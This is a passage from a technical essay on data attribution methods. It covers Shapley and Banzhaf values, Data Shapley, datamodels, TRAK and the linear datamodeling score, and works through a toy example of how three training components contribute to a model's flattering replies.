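| All 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

This breakdown is more useful than the equal totals because it shows that C has no part in the flattery on the first group of prompts and gets two thirds of the credit for it on the second. Additivity allows such a breakdown only for scores that are sums or averages over prompts, which excludes a pass mark, a worst case or a ratio of two rates.

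Efficiency is the most disputed axiom because it forces the analyst to divide every interaction among the components. The 30 points that appear only when A and C are both present belong to neither component alone, but under the axioms each gets 15. Without this constraint, an analyst could report A's effect, C's effect and their interaction as three separate numbers.

Ghorbani and Zou left efficiency out of their argument. They claimed that a rule must be the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, if it gives zero value to useless sources, gives equal value to interchangeable ones and is additive across scores. This is wrong as stated, because many other rules also meet these three conditions. Leave-one-out effects do, and for the flattering model they are 0, 0 and 30, which is not a multiple of the Shapley values of 20, 20 and 20.

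Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that data valuation doesn't need efficiency, the requirement that the values sum to the model's performance. Their simplest argument is that people often want values to rank training examples, for instance to find bad labels. Multiplying every value by ten changes the total but not the ranking. They add that the requirement may be neither sensible nor verifiable in practice. Wang and Jia note that a performance score often has no direct connection to money, so there is no total that the values need to match.

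That is convincing for cleaning a dataset. But asking what share of the 60 points is due to A assumes that the shares add up to 60, so dropping efficiency changes the question.

### Semivalues and the Banzhaf value

A semivalue is a rule that satisfies dummy, symmetry and linearity, but not necessarily efficiency. Every semivalue is a weighted average of a component's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition it joins:

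$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k} w_k = 1$$

The Shapley value is one semivalue. Leave-one-out and add-one-in are two more. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of a voter's influence in weighted voting systems, gives every coalition the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. With three components, the weights are:

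| Rule | Joining nothing | Joining one other component (each case) | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add-one-in | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A adds 30 to the empty coalition, 0 to B, 60 to C and 0 to B and C together, so its Banzhaf value is 90/4 = 22.5. B has the same value. C adds 0 to the empty coalition and 30 to each of the other three, so its value is also 22.5. The three values sum to 67.5, which is 7.5 more than the total of 60.

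Scaling the three values down until they sum to 60 breaks linearity, because the result depends on whether the analyst rescales before or after adding up the prompts. For the 30 prompts that need only A or B, the Banzhaf values are 15, 15 and 0, which already have the right total. For the 30 that also need C, they are 7.5, 7.5 and 22.5, and scaling them to a total of 30 gives 6, 6 and 18. Adding the two groups gives A and B 21 each and C 18. Scaling the values for the whole test set instead gives 20 each.

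Semivalues differ in how much weight they give to coalitions of different sizes. Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions when the components are single training examples. Adding one example to a large dataset changes performance very little, and noise easily hides the change. They took 200 examples from each of four datasets, flipped 10% of the labels, and compared the marginal contributions of examples with and without flipped labels. The contributions of the two groups differed clearly in small coalitions but overlapped in coalitions of more than about 150 examples. The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so it includes a lot of this noise.

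The Beta Shapley paper proposes an alternative to the Shapley value that has two adjustable parameters. One setting reproduces the Shapley value itself, and others shift the weight towards small coalitions or towards leave-one-out. In the paper's experiments, Beta Shapley found mislabelled examples better than existing methods. The paper also proves that two semivalues with the same total for every value function must be identical, so choosing what the values should sum to also determines the weights.

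The argument for small coalitions doesn't apply well to a pipeline with three components. A small coalition there is a pipeline with nearly everything suspicious removed, which may be the one least like anything the developers would release. Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value for a different reason, which is that its rankings withstand more noise in the scores.

### How the list of components changes the shares

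The axioms apply only after someone has decided what the components are. Suppose that the makers of the flattering model treat A and B as one component called "warm text". If warm text joins first, it gets 30 and C gets 30. If C joins first, it gets 0 and warm text gets 60. Averaging the two orders gives warm text 45 and C 15, although A and B got 40 between them as separate components and C got 20.

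Training is the same in both cases. C adds its 30 points whenever some source of flattery is already present. When A and B are listed separately, at least one of them comes before C in four of the six orders, but when warm text is a single component, it comes before C in only one of the two orders.

Splitting C has an effect too, and its direction depends on how the halves work together:

| List of components | A and B together | C in total |
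|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 20 |
| A and B merged, C | 45 | 15 |
| A, B, and two halves of C that are both necessary | 35 | 25 |
| A, B, and two halves of C, either of which is enough | 45 | 15 |

If the makers paid their data suppliers by Shapley value, the suppliers of A and B could register as one company and receive 45 instead of 40. No axiom determines which list is right. A health centre's value also need not equal the sum of its patients' values.

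A component's share also depends on whether the other components are fixed as present or absent. If C is the only component under examination, its share is 30 when A and B are fixed parts of the pipeline and 0 when the makers have already deleted them. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) examines a related issue in data markets, namely how one owner's exact value changes as the number of other owners grows.

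### Data Shapley on real datasets

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019 as Data Shapley, while Jia and colleagues developed the idea in parallel. Exact values would have required a separate training run for every subset of the data, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling random orderings of the training examples.

In one of their main experiments, they searched for mislabelled examples in 3,000 emails from a spam dataset with 600 wrong labels, 1,000 flower photographs with 100, and 1,000 pictures of clothing with 100. They inspected the examples from the lowest Shapley value upwards and found the mislabelled ones early in all three datasets, earlier than with leave-one-out values. In a separate test with photographs of dogs and fish, the value of corrupted images fell as the researchers added more noise to them.

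They also estimated the value of 1,000 patients' records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, for predicting breast cancer, and did the same for skin cancer. Removing the most valuable patients made the predictions worse, while removing the least valuable ones improved them. Adding new patients who resembled the high-value ones improved performance faster than adding patients at random.

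When each health centre was treated as one component, Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Across all the centres, age was the strongest predictor, with older people more likely to get the disease. In Nottingham, there was no significant age difference between patients who developed colon cancer and those who didn't. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the centre's unusual population explains its negative value. This is plausible, but they report no test in which they changed the age mix.

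Other experiments used the values to adapt a model to new data. In one, the researchers collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from an image search and valued each by how much it helped the model on pictures that experts had taken and labelled. They deleted the pictures with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values. Accuracy on a separate set of expert pictures rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. A similar procedure raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% on a test set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. Only 21% of the training pictures were of women. Every picture with a negative value was of a man, and the top fifth by value were of women.

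These results show that the values can be useful for ranking and reweighting data. They are weaker evidence that the division is fair, because none of the tasks depends on the values having the right total. Ghorbani and Zou wrote that their conditions may be undesirable in some settings, that the values leave out considerations such as privacy, and that they were not proposing to pay people exactly what the formula gives. They saw Data Shapley as more useful for the insight it provides.

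The aim of data selection is to pick the best training set of a given size. Some studies found that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values worked much better than choosing at random, and others found no advantage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the discrepancy in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

They proved that, without any restriction on the value function, someone who knows only the Shapley values has no way to choose the better of two training subsets that is guaranteed to beat a coin flip. A dataset of $n$ examples has $2^n - 1$ non-empty coalitions, each with its own score, and the Shapley value reduces these scores to $n$ numbers. For any set of Shapley values and any two subsets, there is a value function with those Shapley values under which the first subset is at least as good, and another under which the second is better.

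Their illustration has three clients who pool data, and a test set that covers three kinds of case equally. In one scenario, each client has data on a different kind. In the other, clients 1 and 2 have the same data on two kinds, and client 3 has data on the remaining kind. Each client's value is 1/3 in both scenarios. Yet clients 1 and 2 together do as well as clients 1 and 3 in the first scenario, but worse than them in the second.

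The flattering model has the same problem. If its makers can keep only two of the three components and want as little flattery as possible, they should keep A and B, which gives 30%, while either other pair gives 60%. The three components have equal Shapley values, so the values don't show which pair to keep.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible value functions, and real ones have more structure. Wang and colleagues proved that Data Shapley selects optimally from a mixture of good and bad examples if replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score and the number to be selected equals the number of good examples. This fits the method's success with mislabelled data. More generally, the method works when each example has a fixed weight and the score depends only on the total weight, never falling as the total rises. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating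 the real value function with one of this kind and using the quality of the fit to predict whether Data Shapley will select well. In their experiments, the quality of the fit correlated strongly with how well Data Shapley selected.

No function of this kind fits the flattering model. C alone scores less than B alone, so C would need a smaller weight than B. A and C together would then weigh less than A and B together, yet A and C score 60 while A and B score 30. A single fixed weight for each component can't represent this kind of amplification, which seems more likely between different stages of training than between similar examples in one dataset.

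### How the score changes the shares

The makers of the flattering model might care only whether it passes a release rule, which fails a model if at least 50% of its replies are flattering. The score is then 1 for a failing model and 0 for any other. The only coalitions that fail are A with C, B with C, and all three components. Adding C makes the model fail in four of the six orders, adding A does in one, and adding B does in one. C therefore gets two thirds of the failure, and A and B get one sixth each.

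Changing the score can alter the shares even if the new score, unlike a pass mark, keeps all the information in the old one. Suppose the makers instead measure the chance that two randomly chosen replies are both flattering. This is the square of the original rate, so 30% becomes 9% and 60% becomes 36%. Both scores rank models in the same order.

| Behaviour score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of flattering replies | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
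| Chance that two random replies both flatter | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Whether at least 50% of replies flatter | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, make this a general criticism. Developers often use a score only to decide which model is best. Any strictly increasing transformation of the score leads to the same decision, so the task gives no reason to prefer one version. But the Shapley values differ between versions. Such a transformation also changes the size of leave-one-out effects, but not their ranking.

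Small coalitions are another source of arbitrariness. Diehl and Wilson give the example of ordinary linear regression with 1,000 records and 100 variables. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, but the Shapley formula still requires a score for those coalitions. An analyst could switch to a different kind of regression or give all of these coalitions the score of an untrained model. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the model that anyone will use.

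The same thing could happen with a training pipeline. The makers of the flattering model might decide that a pipeline with only one of the three components is too incomplete to test, and give it the same score as the empty coalition. A and B would then get 15 each and C would get 30, even though the full pipeline and all the pairs kept their scores.

Diehl and Wilson measured these effects on five datasets, favouring ones about medical and social outcomes. They scaled the Shapley values so that the average person's data earned one unit. In a credit dataset, changing how coalitions smaller than a tenth of the data were treated could raise the median person's payout by about five units, and some people's by as much as 15. Banzhaf rankings were much more stable under this change, because the Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight when there are many examples, but they were about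 as unstable as Shapley rankings under changes to the score. For 2% to 5% of the examples, such choices decided whether a filter that drops the lowest-valued tenth would remove them.

A dishonest analyst could exploit this freedom. Training the models takes most of the compute, and rescoring them often takes little, so the analyst can try many defensible scores and publish whichever favours a particular group. Even an honest analyst has little guidance on which score to use.

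The effect of this choice varies greatly between datasets. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked 100 training examples from each of eight datasets by value under two standard scores for yes-or-no classification. The scores were accuracy and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

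With Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on the Breast dataset, 0.38 on 2dplanes, −0.19 on Titanic and −0.47 on Credit. On Titanic and Credit, examples that ranked high under one score tended to rank low under the other. Banzhaf values agreed much better, with correlations of at least 0.75 on seven of the eight datasets. On the remaining dataset, the correlation was 0.40 with Banzhaf values and 0.67 with Shapley values.

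Linearity helps explain the differences. Tamine and colleagues note that most common scores for such classifiers depend on how often the model predicts yes and how often it does so correctly. To a first approximation, each score is a weighted sum of these two rates. Each training example can therefore be plotted as a point on a plane, with its values for the two rates as coordinates. Each score corresponds to a direction on that plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. If the points lie close to a straight line through the origin, changing direction seldom changes the order. Banzhaf values tend to lie close to such a line. On the Titanic data, this is because they give most weight to middle-sized coalitions, where an example's effects on the two rates are correlated.

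The researchers turned this picture into a measure of how far one can rotate the direction before a given number of pairs swap places. The measure takes almost no extra computation once the values are available, so analysts have little reason to skip it. Linearity also helps developers combine two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They can compute the values for each goal once, then obtain the values for any weighting of the two without more training.

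Even with a fixed score, Shapley values depend on the test set. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test examples without changing the training data or the model. In both artificial and real datasets, Shapley values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive. The study used a classifier that labels each test example from the most similar training examples, which makes Shapley values quick to compute. Noise changes which training examples are most similar to each test example, and so which ones get the credit.

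This mechanism is specific to that kind of classifier, but noisy measurement can have a similar effect elsewhere. Suppose the grader of the flattering model's replies gets a random 10% of them wrong, in both directions. An actual rate of 0% would appear as 10%, and a rate of 60% as 58%. That would leave only 48 points to divide, so each component would get 16 instead of 20. In this simple case the proportions would stay the same, but a payment per point would be lower.

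Shen and colleagues propose correcting the noisy values by stretching and shifting them until their spread and the proportion of positive ones match the values from the clean test set. This brings the overall distribution much closer to the original, but it uses statistics from the clean valuation, and someone who already has that valuation doesn't need to correct the noisy one. Matching the distribution also doesn't guarantee that each training example gets its original value back.

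### When a total has to be divided

None of these criticisms includes a better way to divide the 60 points, and people sometimes have to divide a total, as when a company has a fixed sum to pay its data suppliers. The company will follow some rule, even if it never states it. Paying in proportion to leave-one-out effects would give everything to the supplier of C, while paying in proportion to add-one-in effects would split the sum equally between the suppliers of A and B.

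A person who dislikes the result of a Shapley value calculation can identify the assumption they reject, which is harder to do with most informal ways of apportioning credit or blame. A supplier who thinks earlier contributions deserve more rejects symmetry, and one who thinks nobody has earned the interaction between A and C rejects efficiency. Someone who accepts the four axioms, the list of components and the value function must also accept the division, even if they don't regard a share as a causal effect.

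Diehl and Wilson reply that the axioms gain practical legitimacy only when the people affected agree, particularly on how to define and score the pipelines that nobody used. Leave-one-out also requires such agreement, but about far fewer pipelines. The suppliers could settle the list of components, the score and the treatment of small coalitions before anyone trains a model, which would at least stop the analyst from choosing them to favour one supplier. With three components, the analyst could also publish the scores of all eight coalitions so that others can apply a different rule.

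## Datamodels

Training a model on every coalition is practical only with a handful of components. With 50,000 training images there are $2^{50{,}000}$ coalitions, and nobody can train models on more than a tiny sample of them. A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that an analyst fits to such a sample to predict the scores of the other coalitions. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced the method in *Datamodels* (2022) and tested it on image classifiers.

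### Fitting a datamodel

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each datamodel concerns a single target image, such as one test photograph of a dog. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the training images, for example half.
2. Train a new classifier from scratch on that subset.
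3. Run the classifier on the target image and record its output as a number.
4. After many repetitions, fit a linear function that predicts the output from the list of images in the subset.

The fitted function has the form

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the amount that training image $i$ adds to the prediction whenever it is present. The function uses no information about what the images show. To choose the coefficients, the researchers minimised the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

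$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(S_j) - y_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

Here $y_j$ is the output recorded after training on subset $S_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, which suits the assumption that the prediction for one photograph depends on relatively few training images. An unpenalised fit to 300,000 trained classifiers predicted the outputs for new subsets less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000.

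Ilyas and colleagues recorded the correct-class margin, which is the raw score a classifier gives the correct class minus the highest raw score it gives any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Recording only 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would have left nothing to fit for over 30% of the test images, which were either always classified correctly or always misclassified. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 200 classifiers on one subset and found that, of the four outputs they tried, only the margin varied in the bell-shaped way that suits least squares.

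### A linear fit to the flattering model

The flattering model has only eight coalitions, so we can fit a linear function to all of them, with no sampling and no penalty. Every coefficient is 22.5 and the intercept is 0.

| Components included | Actual score | Predicted score | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 0 | 22.5 | −22.5 |
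| A and B | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| A and C | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| B and C | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 60 | 67.5 | −7.5 |

The fit accounts for about 69% of the variance in the scores ($R^2 \approx 0.69$). It misses the rest because a linear function gives each component the same effect in every coalition. It predicts that C alone will produce 22.5% flattery, but C alone produces none because it has nothing to amplify. For A and C together, it predicts 45%, while the actual figure is 60%.

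The errors matter to someone deciding what to delete. According to the fit, deleting A from the full pipeline lowers the score by 22.5, but the actual change is zero. For deleting A and B together, the predicted drop is 45, but the actual drop is 60.

Adding one term for whether A and B are both present would raise $R^2$ to 0.92. But 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, too many to give each its own term.

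### Banzhaf and Shapley values as regressions

The coefficient of 22.5 is also each component's Banzhaf value, which is the average of its marginal contributions. B and C appear equally often in the coalitions with A and the coalitions without it, so A's coefficient is the difference between the average score with A, 45, and the average score without it, 22.5. That difference is also the average of A's four marginal contributions.

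*Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves in general that an unweighted least-squares fit over all coalitions returns the Banzhaf values. The intercept is the average score minus half the sum of the coefficients, which here is 33.75 − 33.75 = 0. In *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), Liu, Witter and colleagues prove a version with no separate intercept, in which presence counts as +½ and absence as −½. They use it to estimate Banzhaf values from a random sample of coalitions.

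The Shapley values are the solution to a weighted version of the problem, a result that Liu and colleagues credit to Charnes and colleagues (1988) and to Lundberg and Lee (2017). With $n$ components, a coalition of size $s$ has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the fitted function must match both scores exactly, which makes the efficiency axiom a constraint on the regression. In the flattering model, the other six coalitions have equal weights, and the regression assigns 20 to each component. The prediction for the full pipeline is then exactly 60, but the total squared error over the eight rows rises from 1,350 to 1,500.

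*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes both values as best approximations to a component's marginal contributions, each using different probabilities for the coalitions the component might join. An analyst who chooses how to sample subsets therefore also chooses which kind of value to estimate, perhaps without realising it.

### The subset fraction

The fraction $\alpha$ is part of that decision. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses a close variant in which each component enters the subset independently with probability $p$. It proves that, without a penalty, each component's coefficient in the best linear fit equals its average marginal contribution to subsets drawn this way. For the flattering model, that gives $30(1-p^2)$ for A and for B, and $30\,(1-(1-p)^2)$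 for C.

| Probability of inclusion, $p$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 29.7 |
| close to 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The top row contains the add-one-in effects and the bottom row contains the leave-one-out effects. When $p$ is high, B is usually present already, so A seldom adds anything. The ranking reverses at $p = 1/2$. Averaging the coefficients over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives each component's Shapley value, which is 20.

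Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the training subsets are large, each contains many similar images, and the classifier does well on the photograph every time. The datamodel may then give each of those images almost no weight, even if their combined effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, so the fit can spread the group's effect over its members. Large subsets work better for an unusual photograph that depends on just a few training images, because the output changes only when one of those few is missing.

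Their experiments fit this account. For one test image, a datamodel fitted with $\alpha$ = 10% revealed a set of near-duplicates in the training data that the 50% datamodel did not, and for other images the reverse happened. Smaller subsets also produce worse classifiers. Accuracy was 93% with all the training images, 90% with half and 72% with a tenth, so a datamodel fitted at 10% describes classifiers much weaker than the one developers would use.

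### Accuracy on image classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 datamodels by drawing new random halves of the training set, training 100 classifiers on each half and averaging their margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This was surprising in 2022 because training a neural network involves hundreds of updates to a complicated nonlinear function. The researchers wrote that they had very little justification for expecting a linear function to predict the outcome.

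The correlation pools all the test images, which makes the datamodels' predictions look somewhat better than they are. Some images have large margins and others small ones whichever half of the training set the classifier trains on, and datamodels can predict those differences with their intercepts alone. The paper also plots three randomly chosen images separately, and the relation between predicted and actual margins is close to linear for each.

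In a second experiment, the researchers tested how few training images they had to remove to make a classifier get a particular test image wrong. For each of 300 test images, they removed the training images with the largest coefficients, retrained, and estimated how many removals brought the average margin to zero. They report in the paper's introduction that removing fewer than 200 training images is enough for half of the test images, but in the detailed results they give the figure as 250 or fewer. Either number is at most 0.5% of the training set. The set to remove is different for each test image.

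The researchers checked these estimates directly by retraining the classifier. Removing exactly the estimated number of images produced the error in only 67% of cases, so they removed 20% more, which raised the success rate to 92%. To make the classifier fail on a fifth of the test images, the best of the other selection methods they tried had to remove over 600 training images per test image, compared with 40 for the datamodels.

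Most of these removals left far more than half of the training set, although the researchers had fitted the datamodels to random halves. They compared predicted and actual changes in margin after removing between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, from the full set. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images, for which they had fitted the datamodels to random three-quarters of the data. When they removed up to 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, about 20% of the set, the predictions became less precise but the correlation stayed high.

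So the fit remained good outside the sampled subset size, at least for removals of this kind. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted changes are the right size, since the correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were half the true effect.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this type of test into a general measure for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Suppose that a method gives training example $i$ a score $\tau_i$. The analyst draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of a fixed size, retrains on each, and records the output $y(S_j)$. The LDS is then

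$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{y(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. The LDS is 1 if the summed scores put the subsets in the same order as the retrained outputs, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Analysts usually average it over many targets. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as a standard metric, and define it using outputs averaged over seeds, because random variation in retraining otherwise lowers the score.

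The LDS allows comparisons between methods that work in completely different ways, but the result depends on the subset size. In the flattering model, we can compute it over the three pairs or over the three single components:

| Method | Scores for A, B, C | LDS over pairs | LDS over single components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Add-one-in | 30, 30, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 20, 20, 20 | undefined | undefined |
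| Banzhaf | 22.5, 22.5, 22.5 | undefined | undefined |

Leave-one-out gets the highest possible LDS on pairs of components and the lowest possible on single components. The Shapley and Banzhaf values predict the same output for every subset of a given size, so their predictions give no ranking to correlate with the actual outputs. Such extreme scores would be rarer with thousands of training examples, but an LDS measured on random halves of the training set would still be evidence only about random halves, not about subsets of other sizes.

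### Datamodels for language models

Retraining a language model thousands of times is seldom practical, so researchers usually estimate the coefficients with TRAK, which uses the gradients of a few trained models. Park and colleagues introduced TRAK alongside the LDS.

*DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used such estimates to choose pretraining text from about 217 million passages of a web crawl. It estimated each passage's effect on the model's loss on a few target tasks, such as reading comprehension, and kept the passages predicted to lower that loss most. On a range of other tests, models trained on the selected text did as well as models trained with twice the compute on random passages. Choosing passages by their resemblance to supposedly high-quality text did no better than choosing at random.

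Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, asked whether a smaller model could supply the coefficients for a larger one. They selected pretraining text for a 760-million-parameter model using datamodels of models with 125 million parameters or more. The selected text beat random text at every size, and the benefit began to shrink only when the smaller model's training used about a quarter of the larger one's compute.

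These are good results for data selection, but they don't show that the coefficients are accurate, because selection requires only that the highest-ranked passages be better than average. When Khaddaj and colleagues measured the LDS of TRAK directly, on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best result was about 0.21. They attribute the low score to the estimation methods and the randomness of training. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how such estimates can still be useful. One of TRAK's approximations, which treats the model's output as linear in its weights, introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The paper's formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

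Engstrom and colleagues point out that a linear datamodel assigns each example a fixed effect whatever else is in the training set. Their selection rule therefore gives the second copy of a useful passage as much credit as the first.

### When a linear function is enough

Saunshi and colleagues used harmonic analysis to find out when a linear datamodel can succeed. The method splits a value function into an overall average, a part for each component, a part for each pair, and so on up to the full set. Over random coalitions these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. The best linear fit keeps the average and the parts for single components. Its mean squared error is exactly the sum of the variances of all the other parts:

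$$\text{error} = \sum_{|T| \ge 2} \hat{f}_T^{\,2}$$

where $\hat{f}_T$ is the size of the part for coalition $T$. For the flattering model, with each component present half of the time, the variance divides as follows:

| Part of the value function | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | 69.2% |
| A with B | 23.1% |
| A with C | 2.6% |
| B with C | 2.6% |
| All three together | 2.6% |

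Most of the error comes from the redundancy between A and B. C's amplification causes less, because a random coalition usually contains A or B, so C's own coefficient captures much of the effect.

A linear fit therefore works when the parts for pairs and larger groups are small. Saunshi and colleagues relate this to noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are when two random training sets share only some of their examples. They prove that high stability limits the error of the best linear fit. They also argue that large datasets should be stable, since training on two large random samples from the same source produces similar models. Estimating stability takes far fewer training runs than fitting a datamodel, so an analyst could check in advance whether a linear fit is likely to work.

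However, an output that never changes is also perfectly stable, and a linear function fits it perfectly without explaining anything. In their experiment on 1,000 test examples, the estimated error of the best linear fit was below 10% for almost half of the examples, but that is a percentage of the mean squared output, which includes the constant part. By the same measure, the error for the flattering model is exactly 10%, even though the fit misses 31% of the variance.

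The fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure and a change in the training data is most likely to change its answer. Part of this pattern may come from measuring error as a percentage of the average margin, because the same error is a smaller percentage of a larger margin.

### Removing one large component

A datamodel can accurately predict how a model behaves after training on random halves of the data and still be wrong about the effect of removing a whole component. Suppose the gushing reviews in A are 5,000 of 50,000 documents, the pipeline has no other source of flattery, and any 1,000 of the reviews are enough to make the model flatter users. Nearly every random half contains between 2,400 and 2,600 of the reviews, so the model flatters equally often after training on any of them. The datamodel gives every review a coefficient of zero and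 predicts the result for each new half perfectly. It also predicts that deleting all 5,000 reviews will change nothing, when doing so would eliminate the flattery.

OLMo 3's preference data may behave similarly. A random half of the dataset would contain about 62,500 of the large-against-small pairs, close to the 75,000 that Blank and colleagues found almost as effective as the full dataset. The rate of sycophancy would therefore probably vary little between random halves, even though removing the whole block lowered it by 10.5 points.

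Saunshi and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a group of training examples can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples removed. In the case they consider, the model gets a test example right if more than half of a group of related training examples are present. When each training example is more likely than not to be included, removing one rarely matters, but removing a large part of the group does.

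Measuring a different output can help. In a smoother version of this example, the probability of a right answer levels off near 1, which hides the effect of additional examples. The log-odds don't level off, and the effects on them add exactly. Ilyas and colleagues' margin is a similar quantity, which may help explain why they could predict the effects of large removals by adding up coefficients.

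No such change of scale would make the flattering model additive. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all score 30, so their scores would stay equal on any new scale. If the effects were additive, adding either component to the other would change the score by the added component's effect, which isn't zero.

For a large component A, it is better to sample whole components, so that some training runs leave out all of A. With a few dozen data sources or stages, a linear model fitted to random coalitions would at least include runs without each one, but its coefficients would still be averages over coalitions that may differ greatly from the pipeline in use.

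## What the calculations cost

Training takes much more compute than the arithmetic in all of these methods, so total compute is roughly proportional to the number of training runs. With $k$ components and $r$ seeds, leave-one-out ablation takes $r(k+1)$ runs. Exact Shapley values require the score of every coalition, which takes $r \times 2^k$ runs. The same runs also give the exact Banzhaf values and the best linear fit without further training.

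| Components | Leave-one-out, 5 seeds | Every coalition, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 55 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 105 | 5,242,880 |

These counts overstate the compute needed when the components belong to different stages, because coalitions can share the early part of their training. The makers of the flattering model can pretrain once with A and once without it. They then fine-tune each model with and without B, and keep a copy of each result before applying the preference stage C. All eight coalitions take two pretraining runs, four fine-tuning runs and four preference runs per seed, while leave-one-out takes two, three and three respectively. Pretraining usually takes far more compute than the later stages, so the exact Shapley values would take hardly more than leave-one-out. The saving shrinks as more components belong to pretraining, because each one doubles the number of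 pretraining runs.

### Sampling random orders

When there are too many coalitions to train, analysts can estimate Shapley values by averaging each component's credit over a random sample of orders, as Ghorbani and Zou did. Averaged over all possible samples, these estimates equal the exact Shapley values. Every order starts with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so once those two are trained, each new order of $k$ components needs at most $k-1$ new runs.

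The error falls with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the flattering model, A's credit has a standard deviation of about 22 points across the six possible orders, so reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 125 sampled orders. Sampling is unnecessary with only eight coalitions, but the example shows how slowly it converges when a component's effect depends heavily on which others are already present.

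Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a guarantee. If a component's marginal contributions all lie within a range of width $R$, then

$$m \ge \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

random orders put all $k$ estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take a range of 60 points, an error of 5 points and a 95% guarantee. Ten components need 432 orders, or nearly 3,900 runs if the analyst never reuses a coalition, when training every coalition once takes only 1,024. A thousand components need 763 orders and about 760,000 runs. That is an enormous improvement on $2^{1000}$, but an error of 5 points is useless there, because 60 points divided among a thousand components is 0.06 each.

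Shares shrink as the list of components grows, so the permitted error has to shrink too. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* works out the rate for one data owner among $I$ owners, assuming that the score depends smoothly on the overall mixture of the pooled data. The owner's Shapley value is then close to

$$\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}}{I}$$

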